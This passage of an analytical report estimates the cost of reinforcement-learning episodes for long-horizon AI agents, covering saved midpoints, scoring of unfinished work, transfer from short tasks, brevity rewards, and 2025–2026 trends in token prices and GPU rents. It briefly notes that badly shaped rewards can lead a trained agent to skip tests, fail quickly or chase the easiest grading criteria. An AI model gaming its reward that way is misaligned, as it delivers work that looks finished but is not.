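The system can start episodes partway through a task by saving the sandbox and context at some point in an earlier episode, then running a new group from there. Suppose a 400-turn task has four equal parts, and half of the attempts that reach each part complete it, so one full attempt in 16 succeeds. A group of eight full episodes costs $421 at Kimi K3's prices. 40% of such groups are useful because they contain both successes and failures, so each useful group costs about $1,050.

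If the developer instead saves the state of a successful episode after turn 300, a group that starts there costs about $180, and 99% of groups are useful. The last quarter of the turns costs 42% as much as the full episode, because the agent rereads a long transcript at every turn. Replacing that transcript with a 20,000-token summary would cut the group's cost to about $39.

The model learns only the last quarter of the task this way. If its success rate on that part rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises only from 6% to 11%. The developer then has to move the starting point earlier, so the model learns the opening decisions, such as the overall design of a program, last and in the longest episodes. Saved states can also become outdated, because the improved model might never reach the situations an older version did. The method also suits few tasks that rely on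 live web pages or outside services.

Scoring unfinished work avoids the need for saved states. Liu and colleagues could stop a 12-hour task after two hours because their reward did not depend on finishing it. A separate system had used each paper and its official code to write detailed criteria, and a judge model scored whatever the agent had produced. The developer therefore pays for only two hours of each episode.

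The quality of the judge limits this method. Liu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's own judge and human-written criteria with a free model, gpt-oss-120b, and automatically written criteria. Both systems ranked three models in the same order, although the cheaper one scored GPT-5 at 61 instead of 52. But those models differ greatly in ability, with official scores of 13, 30 and 52. Training requires the judge to distinguish between eight attempts by the same model, which is much harder.

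A short limit can also reward the wrong strategy. Under a two-hour limit, an agent that writes code for the easiest criteria may outscore one that sets up an experiment whose results would arrive in hour five. Raising the limit in stages reduces this problem, and a final stage with full-length episodes would show whether the model had learned to finish full-length tasks.

### Training on short tasks

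The cheapest option is to train only on short tasks and rely on the model to use the same skills on long ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple reason to expect this to work. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

**H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)**

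| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of the task it can complete. Each further doubling needs a smaller improvement in accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. If a developer could teach those improvements by training on single steps, training episodes would not need to get longer.

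The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. Every turn, it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it was getting fewer than half of the totals right. A model with constant accuracy would have to be wrong on about 4.5% of turns to do that badly.

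Part of the decline came from the model's own earlier errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one response, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. The objection to training on short tasks is therefore weaker for reasoning models, at least when they are given the plan.

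To test transfer directly, Motwani and colleagues linked grade-school mathematics problems into chains, with each answer supplying a number for the next problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward only for the final answer. The table shows its accuracy on chains of different lengths after different kinds of training, with the same amount of compute for each trained model.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
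|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Mixed lengths in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| One to five, in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems barely helped with longer chains. If errors were independent, the untrained model would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill that the model doesn't learn from single problems.

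Training in stages improved the model's results on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any it had trained on, although it still solved under 4% of them. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while training on single problems raised the score to 6.9%. So models can transfer skills to somewhat longer and harder problems, but they may first need practice at combining steps.

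Chaining tasks saves the cost of creating long tasks with reliable checks, but it does not make episodes cheaper, because five one-hour tasks in a row still make a five-hour episode. Motwani and colleagues found that a training set with more short chains and fewer long ones could reach nearly the same accuracy, but only with more training computation.

Agents have shown similar transfer. Lu and colleagues trained an agent with at most two summaries per episode, and allowing more during testing raised its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by up to seven points. Sun and colleagues trained an agent with at most ten branches, but it used 33 on average when it had to answer 50 questions in one session. But 50 separate questions are closer to 50 short tasks than to one long one, so the second result is weak evidence that the agent could handle a project in which each decision depends on earlier ones.

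Transfer between different kinds of task may be even weaker. After reinforcement learning on research papers, KLong solved 314 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and 8 of 48 on a hard set of terminal tasks, up from 7. Both differences could be due to chance. On SEC-bench, a set of computer-security tasks, it solved 23 of 300, up from 15.

### Rewarding brevity

A developer can also reward the model for using fewer tokens on the same task. A simple version is:

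**reward = success × (1 − penalty × tokens used ÷ token limit)**

Shortening an episode reduces its cost by a larger percentage than its length. In Mehta and colleagues' run, episodes fell from 150 steps to 98. At 2,000 tokens per step and Kimi K3's prices, that would lower the cost per episode from $8.51 to $4.03. Their reward had no term for length, so ordinary training can shorten episodes when the model learns to avoid wasted work.

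An explicit reward for brevity can have too much influence if the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight episodes in a group succeed, four using 40% of the token limit and four using 60%, and the penalty is 0.1 times the fraction used. The rewards are 0.96 and 0.94, but after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the four longer episodes had failed. The penalty lets the model learn from a group that would otherwise have taught it nothing, but the update is so large for such a small difference in reward that the model may learn to skip tests that would have caught a rare error. Subtracting the mean without dividing, as Liu and colleagues do, keeps the effect small.

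Penalising the length of failed episodes is riskier. On a task the model almost never solves, most groups contain only failures, and the update would teach the model to fail quickly.

SUPO shows how an accidental penalty can harm training. An episode that reached the limit on turns or summaries without an answer earned zero reward, and Lu and colleagues normally left such episodes out of the update. When they included these episodes, the model learned to avoid long episodes. It made fewer tool calls and stopped writing summaries, and its success rate in episodes with summaries fell to zero during training. Its final score on BrowseComp-Plus was 44%, compared with 53% when such episodes were left out.

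Sun and colleagues had more success because they penalised length only in the main thread, where it was expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, the main thread shrank from about 47,000 tokens to 9,000, while the number of tool calls rose from 73 to 97. The agent moved work into branches that the system could delete.

### Choosing a method for a given task and budget

Training on short tasks, starting from saved states and scoring unfinished work all allow the time horizon to grow without making training episodes longer. The other methods make long episodes cheaper, but episodes still get longer as the horizon grows.

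| Method | When it is worth using | Cost per episode as tasks lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction or folding | Transcripts over about 100,000 tokens, and facts the agent can look up again | Rises about in proportion to length |
| Fixed-size reasoning chunks | Reasoning over about 32,000 tokens that needs little memory | Rises about in proportion to length |
| RC3 | Search agents that will have a long context in use | Rises about in proportion to length, in training only |
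| Longer limits in stages | Too few successes at full length | Rises as before in the last stage |
| Saved midpoints | A sandbox the system can restore, and a check at the end | Depends on the part that remains |
| Scores for unfinished work | Tests or criteria that measure progress | Depends on the chosen time limit |
| Short tasks only | Many short tasks with reliable checks, and a small budget | Stays the same |
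| Brevity rewards | Tasks the model already solves often | Rises as before, from a lower level |

For tasks of an hour or two, compaction and a small reward for brevity may be enough, because the developer can still afford many complete episodes. Compaction also helps with longer tasks, whatever other methods the developer uses, because it removes both the context limit and the quadratic cost.

An episode of a 40-hour task was estimated earlier to cost about $216 at a 50% success rate. A team with $10,000 could run 46 episodes, fewer than six groups of eight, so it would have to train on short tasks or parts of long ones. A laboratory with $1 million could run about 4,600 episodes, enough for 36 training steps of 128 episodes each. That might be enough for a final stage at full length if the model had already learned most of the skills from cheaper episodes.

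The choice of cheaper episodes then depends on the available checks. Software with many separate tests allows unfinished work to be scored, while a task with a single test at the end is better suited to saved midpoints. If a task has no reliable check at any stage, these methods won't provide one, and the developer may have to train the agent to imitate transcripts from a stronger model.

Every method that avoids full-length episodes still needs a test at full length. Running one hundred 40-hour tasks once would cost about $21,600, more than twice the small team's budget. The team could test its model on tasks a few times longer than those it trained on, but it would have no direct evidence of how the model performs on tasks that take a full work week.

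## How fast the cost per token falls, and for which models

Training methods can reduce the number of tokens a developer pays for, but the total cost also depends on the cost of each token. Published estimates of how fast that cost falls range from almost nothing to 1,000-fold a year, mainly because they measure different prices. The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, but the price per token of the best available model falls slowly and sometimes rises. Chip rents rose in 2026. A developer training its newest model therefore gets only part of the rapid decline seen at a fixed level of ability.

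### The price of a fixed level of ability

The fixed-capability price is the price of reaching a given level of performance with whichever model reaches it most cheaply at the time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast it fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them at the time. They then fitted this equation:

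**log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + b × log-odds of the score + c × time**

The term with b accounts for better scores costing more, so c measures how the price of a given score changes over time. They fitted the equation to models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. They found that the price fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

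To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they first restricted the data to open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. They then divided the yearly fall in price by 1.43 to remove the effect of better chips, based on an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. The table gives the yearly fall at each stage, with 90% confidence intervals.

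| Benchmark | All frontier models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, after removing chip gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | |

They estimate that algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3. They define algorithms broadly to include better training data and distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one.

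The estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. Among all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with chip gains included. The chip adjustment matters less. The title of the cited hardware estimate describes a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3 rather than the 1.43 used in the adjustment. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

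The evidence is weakest for agent tasks, which matter most here. SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three benchmarks that involves agents, and its 13 data points are compatible with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues also had no historical prices for cached input, which makes up much of an agent's bill, so they used current prices throughout.

Other data on coding suggests a faster decline. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That is a 64-fold decline per year, though estimates range from 33-fold to 146-fold depending on how the line is fitted. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for $0.0014 per task. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the cost halved every one to two and a half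 months, but this estimate is based on only about a year of data.

Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The WeirdML calculation tracks the cost of each score from when a model first reached it. That model was often large and expensive, so the cost drops very steeply when the first cheap model matches its score. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster for higher scores, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Their data also starts later, so it misses any unusually fast early decline.

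Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5 to 10 times a year overall. In one of its examples, the cost fell because a model with a higher price per token needed far fewer tokens. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini at high reasoning effort in April 2025, and 5 million with GPT-5.2 at low effort in December. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, the price per token must have nearly tripled.

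Epoch AI uses this decline to argue that the high cost of a new ability is temporary. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also warns that the decline might slow, because below some size a model may be too small to act as a capable general agent, however well a developer distils it. It adds that the decline might look faster than it is, because heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in practice.

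### List prices of the leading models

The price per token of the best models has followed a very different trend. The table lists input prices per million tokens. The figures up to 2025 come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, and the later ones come from the companies' price lists.

| Release | Model | Input price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
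| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $15 |
| April 2025 | o3 | $10 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the price per token fell by a factor of 3.75, or 1.4 a year. Since GPT-4 Turbo, it has fallen by a factor of less than 1.1 a year, and since GPT-4o, it has risen. It has risen even more since GPT-5. The earlier estimate of GPT-5's token use implies an average of about $5.60 per million tokens across its input and output prices. The same average for GPT-6.2 Astra is $24, a fourfold rise in 15 months.

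Du fitted a separate trend to each class of model. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle one, so they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices halved every 3.6 years, or fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, but the trend explained only 3% of the variation in prices. Du's definition also makes that trend flatter, because a flagship is any model with an input price above $5, and a leading model leaves the class once its price falls to $5 or less.

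List prices also reflect how much competition a seller faces. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. Du takes this as evidence that the high price of reasoning models came from market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently that expensive to run.

### A large cut in the price of rereading

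The most important price change of 2026 for agents was the fall in the price of cached input, which that table does not show. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists a 90% discount on cached input for Fable 5, which brings the price to $1 per million tokens. On 1 September, Anthropic cut this to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 and left every other price unchanged. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a further cut to $0.20 with Fable 5.2 in November. Eight days later, OpenAI cut its own price from $1 to $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

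The last column below reprices the earlier example of an agent that makes 100 calls. Over those calls, the model writes 40,000 tokens, reads 60,000 for the first time and rereads 5 million from the cache. The totals leave out the extra charge for writing to the cache.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $7.60 |
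| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $3.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $3.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $7.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $4.08 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.02 |

Between June and November, the Fable bill fell by a factor of 2.5 while the headline price fell by 20%. Cached input makes up 66% of the cost in the example, which is realistic. In *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a programmer priced ten days of agent transcripts and found that cached input made up 67% of the cost with Fable 5.

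This fall is a poor guide to future years, because cached input now costs so little that it makes up only a third of the Fable 5.2 bill. Making it free would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.5. A cut to one price, with the others unchanged, also does not show that the computing became cheaper by the same amount, since the old price may have been far above the cost.

A single model has many prices. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists half the standard price for work submitted in batches and three times the standard price for the fastest service, so output can cost $20 or $120 per million tokens. OpenAI still doubles the price of input and cached text for long contexts, which affects the long episodes that agents produce. It also offers 40% off to customers who can wait up to eight hours for a response. That suits single questions, but an agent that makes 100 calls in sequence could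 take more than a month to finish.

### Price per token and price per task

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Franzen compares two Claude models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real repository. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 for new input and output. But Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting averaged $12.82 per task, while Fable 5.2 at a lower setting averaged $6.72 and scored nearly the same. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

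Using fewer tokens can also make the price per token seem to fall faster than it does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. Price cuts explain a factor of 1.25 to 2.5 of the drop, depending on how much of the input came from the cache. The rest must come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

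A training budget should count savings from using fewer tokens under tokens per episode, not cost per token. The length exponents estimated earlier from successive models already include some of these savings. A developer who uses one of those exponents and also assumes that cost per token falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year will count that part twice.

### Better chips, higher rents

A team that rents its chips can calculate its cost per token directly:

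**cost per token = rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour**

Better chips and software raise the number of tokens per hour. But the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% in five months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the rent for older chips like the H100 to fall as newer ones arrived.

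| Date | What the figure measures | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | one-year contracts | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | one-year contracts | $2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | completed rentals | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | advertised rates, median | $3.53 |
| 21 November 2026 | Silicon Data's index | $3.10 |

The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the last from Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page. The figures measure different kinds of rental, so dividing one by another does not give a reliable rate of increase after March. Some estimates of the rise in the earlier period are lower. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Chinese report that puts the rise since October 2025 at 20–30%.

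SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mostly to demand, especially from agents that run many steps at once, but supply was also tight. Memory prices had risen steeply, server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 older GPUs had none left.

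The DeepSWE-Preview run, an example of a small team's training, cost about $18,400 at $2 an hour and would cost about $28,600 at Silicon Data's November figure.

A newer chip lowers the cost per token only if its speed rises by a larger factor than its rent. Silicon Data puts the B200, from the generation after the H100, at $6.94 an hour, or 2.2 times the H100's rent. If it produced three times as many tokens per hour for a given model, the cost per token would fall by a factor of 1.3. The gain should be larger for long episodes, because a B200 has more than twice the H100's memory and can hold more key-value caches at once.

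When chip rents rise, large laboratories start paying more later than others do, because they typically sign four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters that fix the rent on most of their chips. But the income they forgo by using those chips themselves still rises with the market, because another company would pay more for them.

### Token prices fell as rents rose

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, finds that an index of token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

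Silicon Data's token index fell from $0.79 per million tokens on 14 November to $0.65 a week later. The index weights each model's price by usage, so it is far below the price of any leading model and falls when customers switch to cheaper ones, even if no seller changes a price. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that businesses can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model. The fall in the index is good evidence that the average customer pays less per token, but weak evidence that any particular model costs less to run.

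If list prices fall while chips become more expensive, sellers must be producing more tokens per chip, accepting thinner margins or both. The size of each effect is unknown. A seller with the 85% margin discussed earlier could cut its price by 20% without any technical progress and still have a margin of 81%. A developer that trains on its own chips gains nothing from such a cut.

### Why the newest model does not get the full decline

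The fall in the fixed-capability price combines several changes, and only some of them make the newest model cheaper to train.

| What lowers the fixed-capability price | Effect on the cost per token of training the newest model |
|---|---|
| Software that serves a given model more efficiently | Lowers it |
| Chips that do more per dollar | Lowers it, unless rents rise |
| Smaller models that match older, larger ones | None |
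| Models that need fewer tokens | None, but shortens episodes |
| Thinner margins for sellers | None on the developer's own chips |

The newest model may also be larger than its predecessor, which raises the cost of every token. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and V4-Pro uses 49 billion, so the weights require 1.3 times as much computation per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion parameters in total, and its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The leading American laboratories do not publish their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the price increase since GPT-5 is due to larger models.

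At a context of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro's attention design saves far more computation than its extra parameters add. With a short context, most of the computation comes from the weights, so V4-Pro needs more computation than the older model. Developers who train on long tasks therefore gain more from recent designs than price trends based on short questions suggest. But a change of architecture like this gives a one-time saving, and the next one may be smaller.

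Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer. They suggest that the cost of reinforcement learning probably follows the cost of evaluation, since both require a model to generate many long attempts. The 3- to 18-fold figure covers whole benchmark runs, so it includes growth in the number of tokens used as well as any change in the price per token.

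### Training a smaller model instead

A developer can make its cost per token fall at closer to the rate for a fixed level of capability by training a cheaper model. It could train a small model on long tasks from the start, or distil its best model into a smaller one and train that.

OpenAI's November release shows how much this might save. GPT-6.2 Sol's prices per token are a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, and on FrontierCode 2.0 Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. At list prices, a step of 128 episodes like the 100-call example would cost about $520 with Astra and $130 with Sol. A company that mainly wants an affordable agent for tasks of a few hours would probably do better to train the smaller model.

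The case for using a smaller model is weaker for the longest tasks. Suppose Astra, the large model, succeeds in 10% of episodes and Sol, the small one, in 2%. With groups of eight episodes, 57% of Astra's groups would contain a success, compared with 15% of Sol's. Each group with a success would cost about $57 with Astra and $55 with Sol, so using Sol would save almost nothing, even at a quarter of the price.

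Distillation also needs a large model that can already do the work, so the small models it produces make an existing ability cheaper to reproduce. A laboratory trying to build the first agent that can complete a month-long project has no stronger model to imitate. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar divide. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, but closed models held most of the highest scores.

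### A range for the model being trained

For a developer that always trains its newest model, the yearly fall in the cost per token is roughly:

**serving gain × chip gain per dollar ÷ growth in cost from a larger model**

A defensible assumption is that the cost per token falls by a factor of 1 (no change) to 3 each year, with 1.5 as a central guess.

The upper end comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 3 for all algorithmic progress on open-weight models. It is generous to the developer because it assumes that all of that progress comes from more efficient serving rather than from smaller models, and that better chips offset the cost of any growth in model size.

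A reasonable lower value for planning over several years is 1, meaning that the cost per token does not fall. Suppose that better serving and smaller models contributed equally to the factor of 3, or about 1.7 each. If rising rents cancel the gain from better chips, a new model that costs 1.7 times as much per token to run as its predecessor would cancel the remaining gain from serving. The 40% rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 was enough to cancel about a year of normal chip improvement. In a single year, a jump in model size like Moonshot's could even raise the cost per token.

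The central guess is that the cost per token falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This multiplies a serving gain of 1.7 by a chip gain of 1.2, slightly below the long-run trend, and divides by growth in model cost of 1.3, as in DeepSeek's case. List prices of leading models have fallen more slowly since 2023, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year depending on the method, which is a reason to round down.

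These inputs are uncertain, and the factor of 3 has a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. Estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks differ by an order of magnitude, according to a review in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

A team that trains an open-weight model of the same size every year can leave out the growth term. With a serving gain of 1.7 and a normal chip gain of 1.4, its cost per token would fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the team stayed on H100s while rents rose 40%, the cost would fall by a factor of only 1.2.

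## Whether the cost of a training step can stay flat

A developer that always trains its newest model can expect its cost per token to fall by a factor of 1 to 3 each year. Meanwhile, longer tasks increase the number of tokens in each episode. If the number of episodes per step stays the same, and the sandboxes and the weight update remain a small part of the bill, the cost of a step changes each year by this factor:

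**yearly change in cost = h^a ÷ d**

Here h is the factor by which task length grows each year, a is the length exponent, and d is the factor by which the cost per token falls each year. The cost of a training step stays flat or falls only if d is at least h^a.

The table uses three of METR's growth rates for h. A value of 1 means the cost stays flat, and 2 means it doubles every year.

| Growth in task length (h) | Length exponent (a) | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
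|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |

The last column looks reassuring because it assumes that the cost per token falls tenfold a year. That is the most optimistic estimate of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls, and it does not apply to the newest model. If the cost per token does not fall at all, the cost of a step rises in every row.

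For d = 3, the break-even exponent is log(3) ÷ log(h):

- With growth of 3.3 times a year, it is 0.92. A task ten times as long can use up to 8.3 times as many tokens, so agents need to be only slightly more economical per human hour on longer tasks.
- With growth of 7 times a year, it is 0.56. A task ten times as long can use only 3.7 times as many tokens, or about a third as many per human hour.
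- With growth of 10 times a year, it is 0.48, and a task ten times as long can use only three times as many tokens.

The lowest exponent estimated earlier was 0.67, so agents would have to become more economical than the evidence suggests to reach the second or third of these. With the central guess of d = 1.5, the break-even exponents are only 0.34, 0.21 and 0.18.

The first may also be harder to achieve than it looks, because a and h are not independent. Three of the earlier estimates of a combine the same fivefold yearly growth in transcript length with different growth rates for task length, so slower task growth gives a higher exponent. The exponent is 1.35 if task length grows 3.3 times a year and 0.83 if it grows 7 times. Both pairs give h^a = 5. If transcripts really do grow fivefold a year, the cost per token has to fall fivefold a year to compensate, however fast the time horizon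 is growing.

### What long contexts add

The condition so far assumes that a token takes the same amount of compute in a long episode as in a short one. But if an agent keeps its whole transcript, each new token takes more compute as the context grows.

A second exponent, k, can represent this effect:

**yearly change in cost = h^(a × k) ÷ d**

In the earlier Kimi K3 example, doubling the transcript from 200,000 tokens to 400,000 multiplied the cost by 3.4, which makes k about 1.8. With h = 7 and a = 0.8, cheaper tokens then have to offset growth of 16 times a year instead of 4.7. At d = 3, the cost would still be flat only with the slowest task growth and the lowest exponent in the table.

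Compaction brings k back to just above 1. A developer that adopts it saves a lot, but the cost then keeps growing at close to the rates in the table.

### A $480 step after two years

Erdil and colleagues estimate that 64 episodes of one task, which can serve as a small training step, cost $480. The next table shows this cost projected forward, assuming the agent uses compaction and each rate stays constant.

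| Case | h | a | d | Tokens per episode after two years | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 million | $290 | $180 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 11 million | $1,500 | $4,800 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50 million | $4,800 | $48,000 |

The favourable case is harder to believe than the unfavourable one. It requires growth in task length to return to its pre-2025 pace, an exponent below every earlier estimate, and the fastest plausible fall in the cost per token. The unfavourable case uses METR's latest growth rate and an exponent in the middle of the estimated range, so only its assumption about the cost per token is extreme.

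If only one input in the middle case is changed to its favourable value, a training step will still cost $1,200 to $1,500 after two years, about three times what it costs now. At least two inputs would have to be favourable for the cost to stay flat.

The developer could instead keep the bill at $480 by running fewer episodes. In the middle case, that would mean about six episodes after two years instead of 64. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports the effect of a smaller cut on an agent trained on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the agent's score by 16.4 points. The smaller run also had only a quarter as many episodes in total, and the paper does not include a small-group run with the full number of episodes. The loss could therefore come from fewer attempts at each task or from less training overall,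 but a developer cutting episodes to save money would suffer from both.

### If training episodes lengthen more slowly than the horizon

These projections assume that training tasks get longer as fast as the tasks models can do. Nobody outside the leading AI labs knows whether this is true, and there are reasons to think training tasks get longer more slowly.

Published runs still use short episodes. In the AppWorld run, an episode averaged about 11,000 response tokens over 42.5 turns, and fewer than one in 500 reached the 32,000-token limit. The run had 90 steps of 2,880 episodes each and took about 2,690 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, each step cost about $60, or two cents per episode. Episodes became shorter as the agent improved, so generation took up less of each step. This was one academic project on fairly short tasks, so it is weak evidence about training at a leading laboratory,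 but it shows that useful agent training in 2026 did not require episodes of 500,000 tokens.

Long tasks with reliable automatic checks may also be scarce, so even a well-funded laboratory could run short of week-long tasks to train on. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

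Models can also transfer some of what they learn on short tasks to longer ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a paper on training models to reason at length, relies on this. It trains models on short stretches of reasoning that start from summaries of earlier work, so these stretches stay the same length however long the model reasons when it is later used. Ten stretches of 10,000 tokens need roughly a tenth of the attention computation of one stretch of 100,000, not counting the summaries.

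The table shows how slower lengthening changes the result when the length exponent is 0.8. The first number in each cell is for d = 1.5 and the second for d = 3.

| How fast training tasks lengthen | h = 3.3 | h = 7 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the horizon | 1.7 / 0.87 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 2.1 |
| One doubling for every two of the horizon | 1.1 / 0.54 | 1.5 / 0.73 | 1.7 / 0.84 |
| Not at all | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.33 |

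At half the pace, the cost falls in every column if d is 3 and grows by a factor of at most 1.7 a year if d is 1.5. This would be hard to keep up. With h = 7, after two years the horizon would be 49 times as long but the training tasks only 7 times as long, so the model would have to transfer its skills across a gap seven times as wide as at the start. The published experiments on transfer cover much smaller gaps.

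Training on a mixture of lengths only postpones the increase. Suppose a tenth of the episodes are always as long as the horizon, the rest stay the same length, and a long episode initially costs ten times as much as a short one. At the start, the long episodes account for 53% of the step's cost. With the rates of the middle case, the cost of the step doubles in the first year and rises 2.8-fold in the second, because the long episodes soon make up nearly all of it.

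### A flat share of a growing budget

A step can become more expensive every year and still take the same share of a developer's spending. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, the share stays flat or falls when:

**h^a ≤ d × g**

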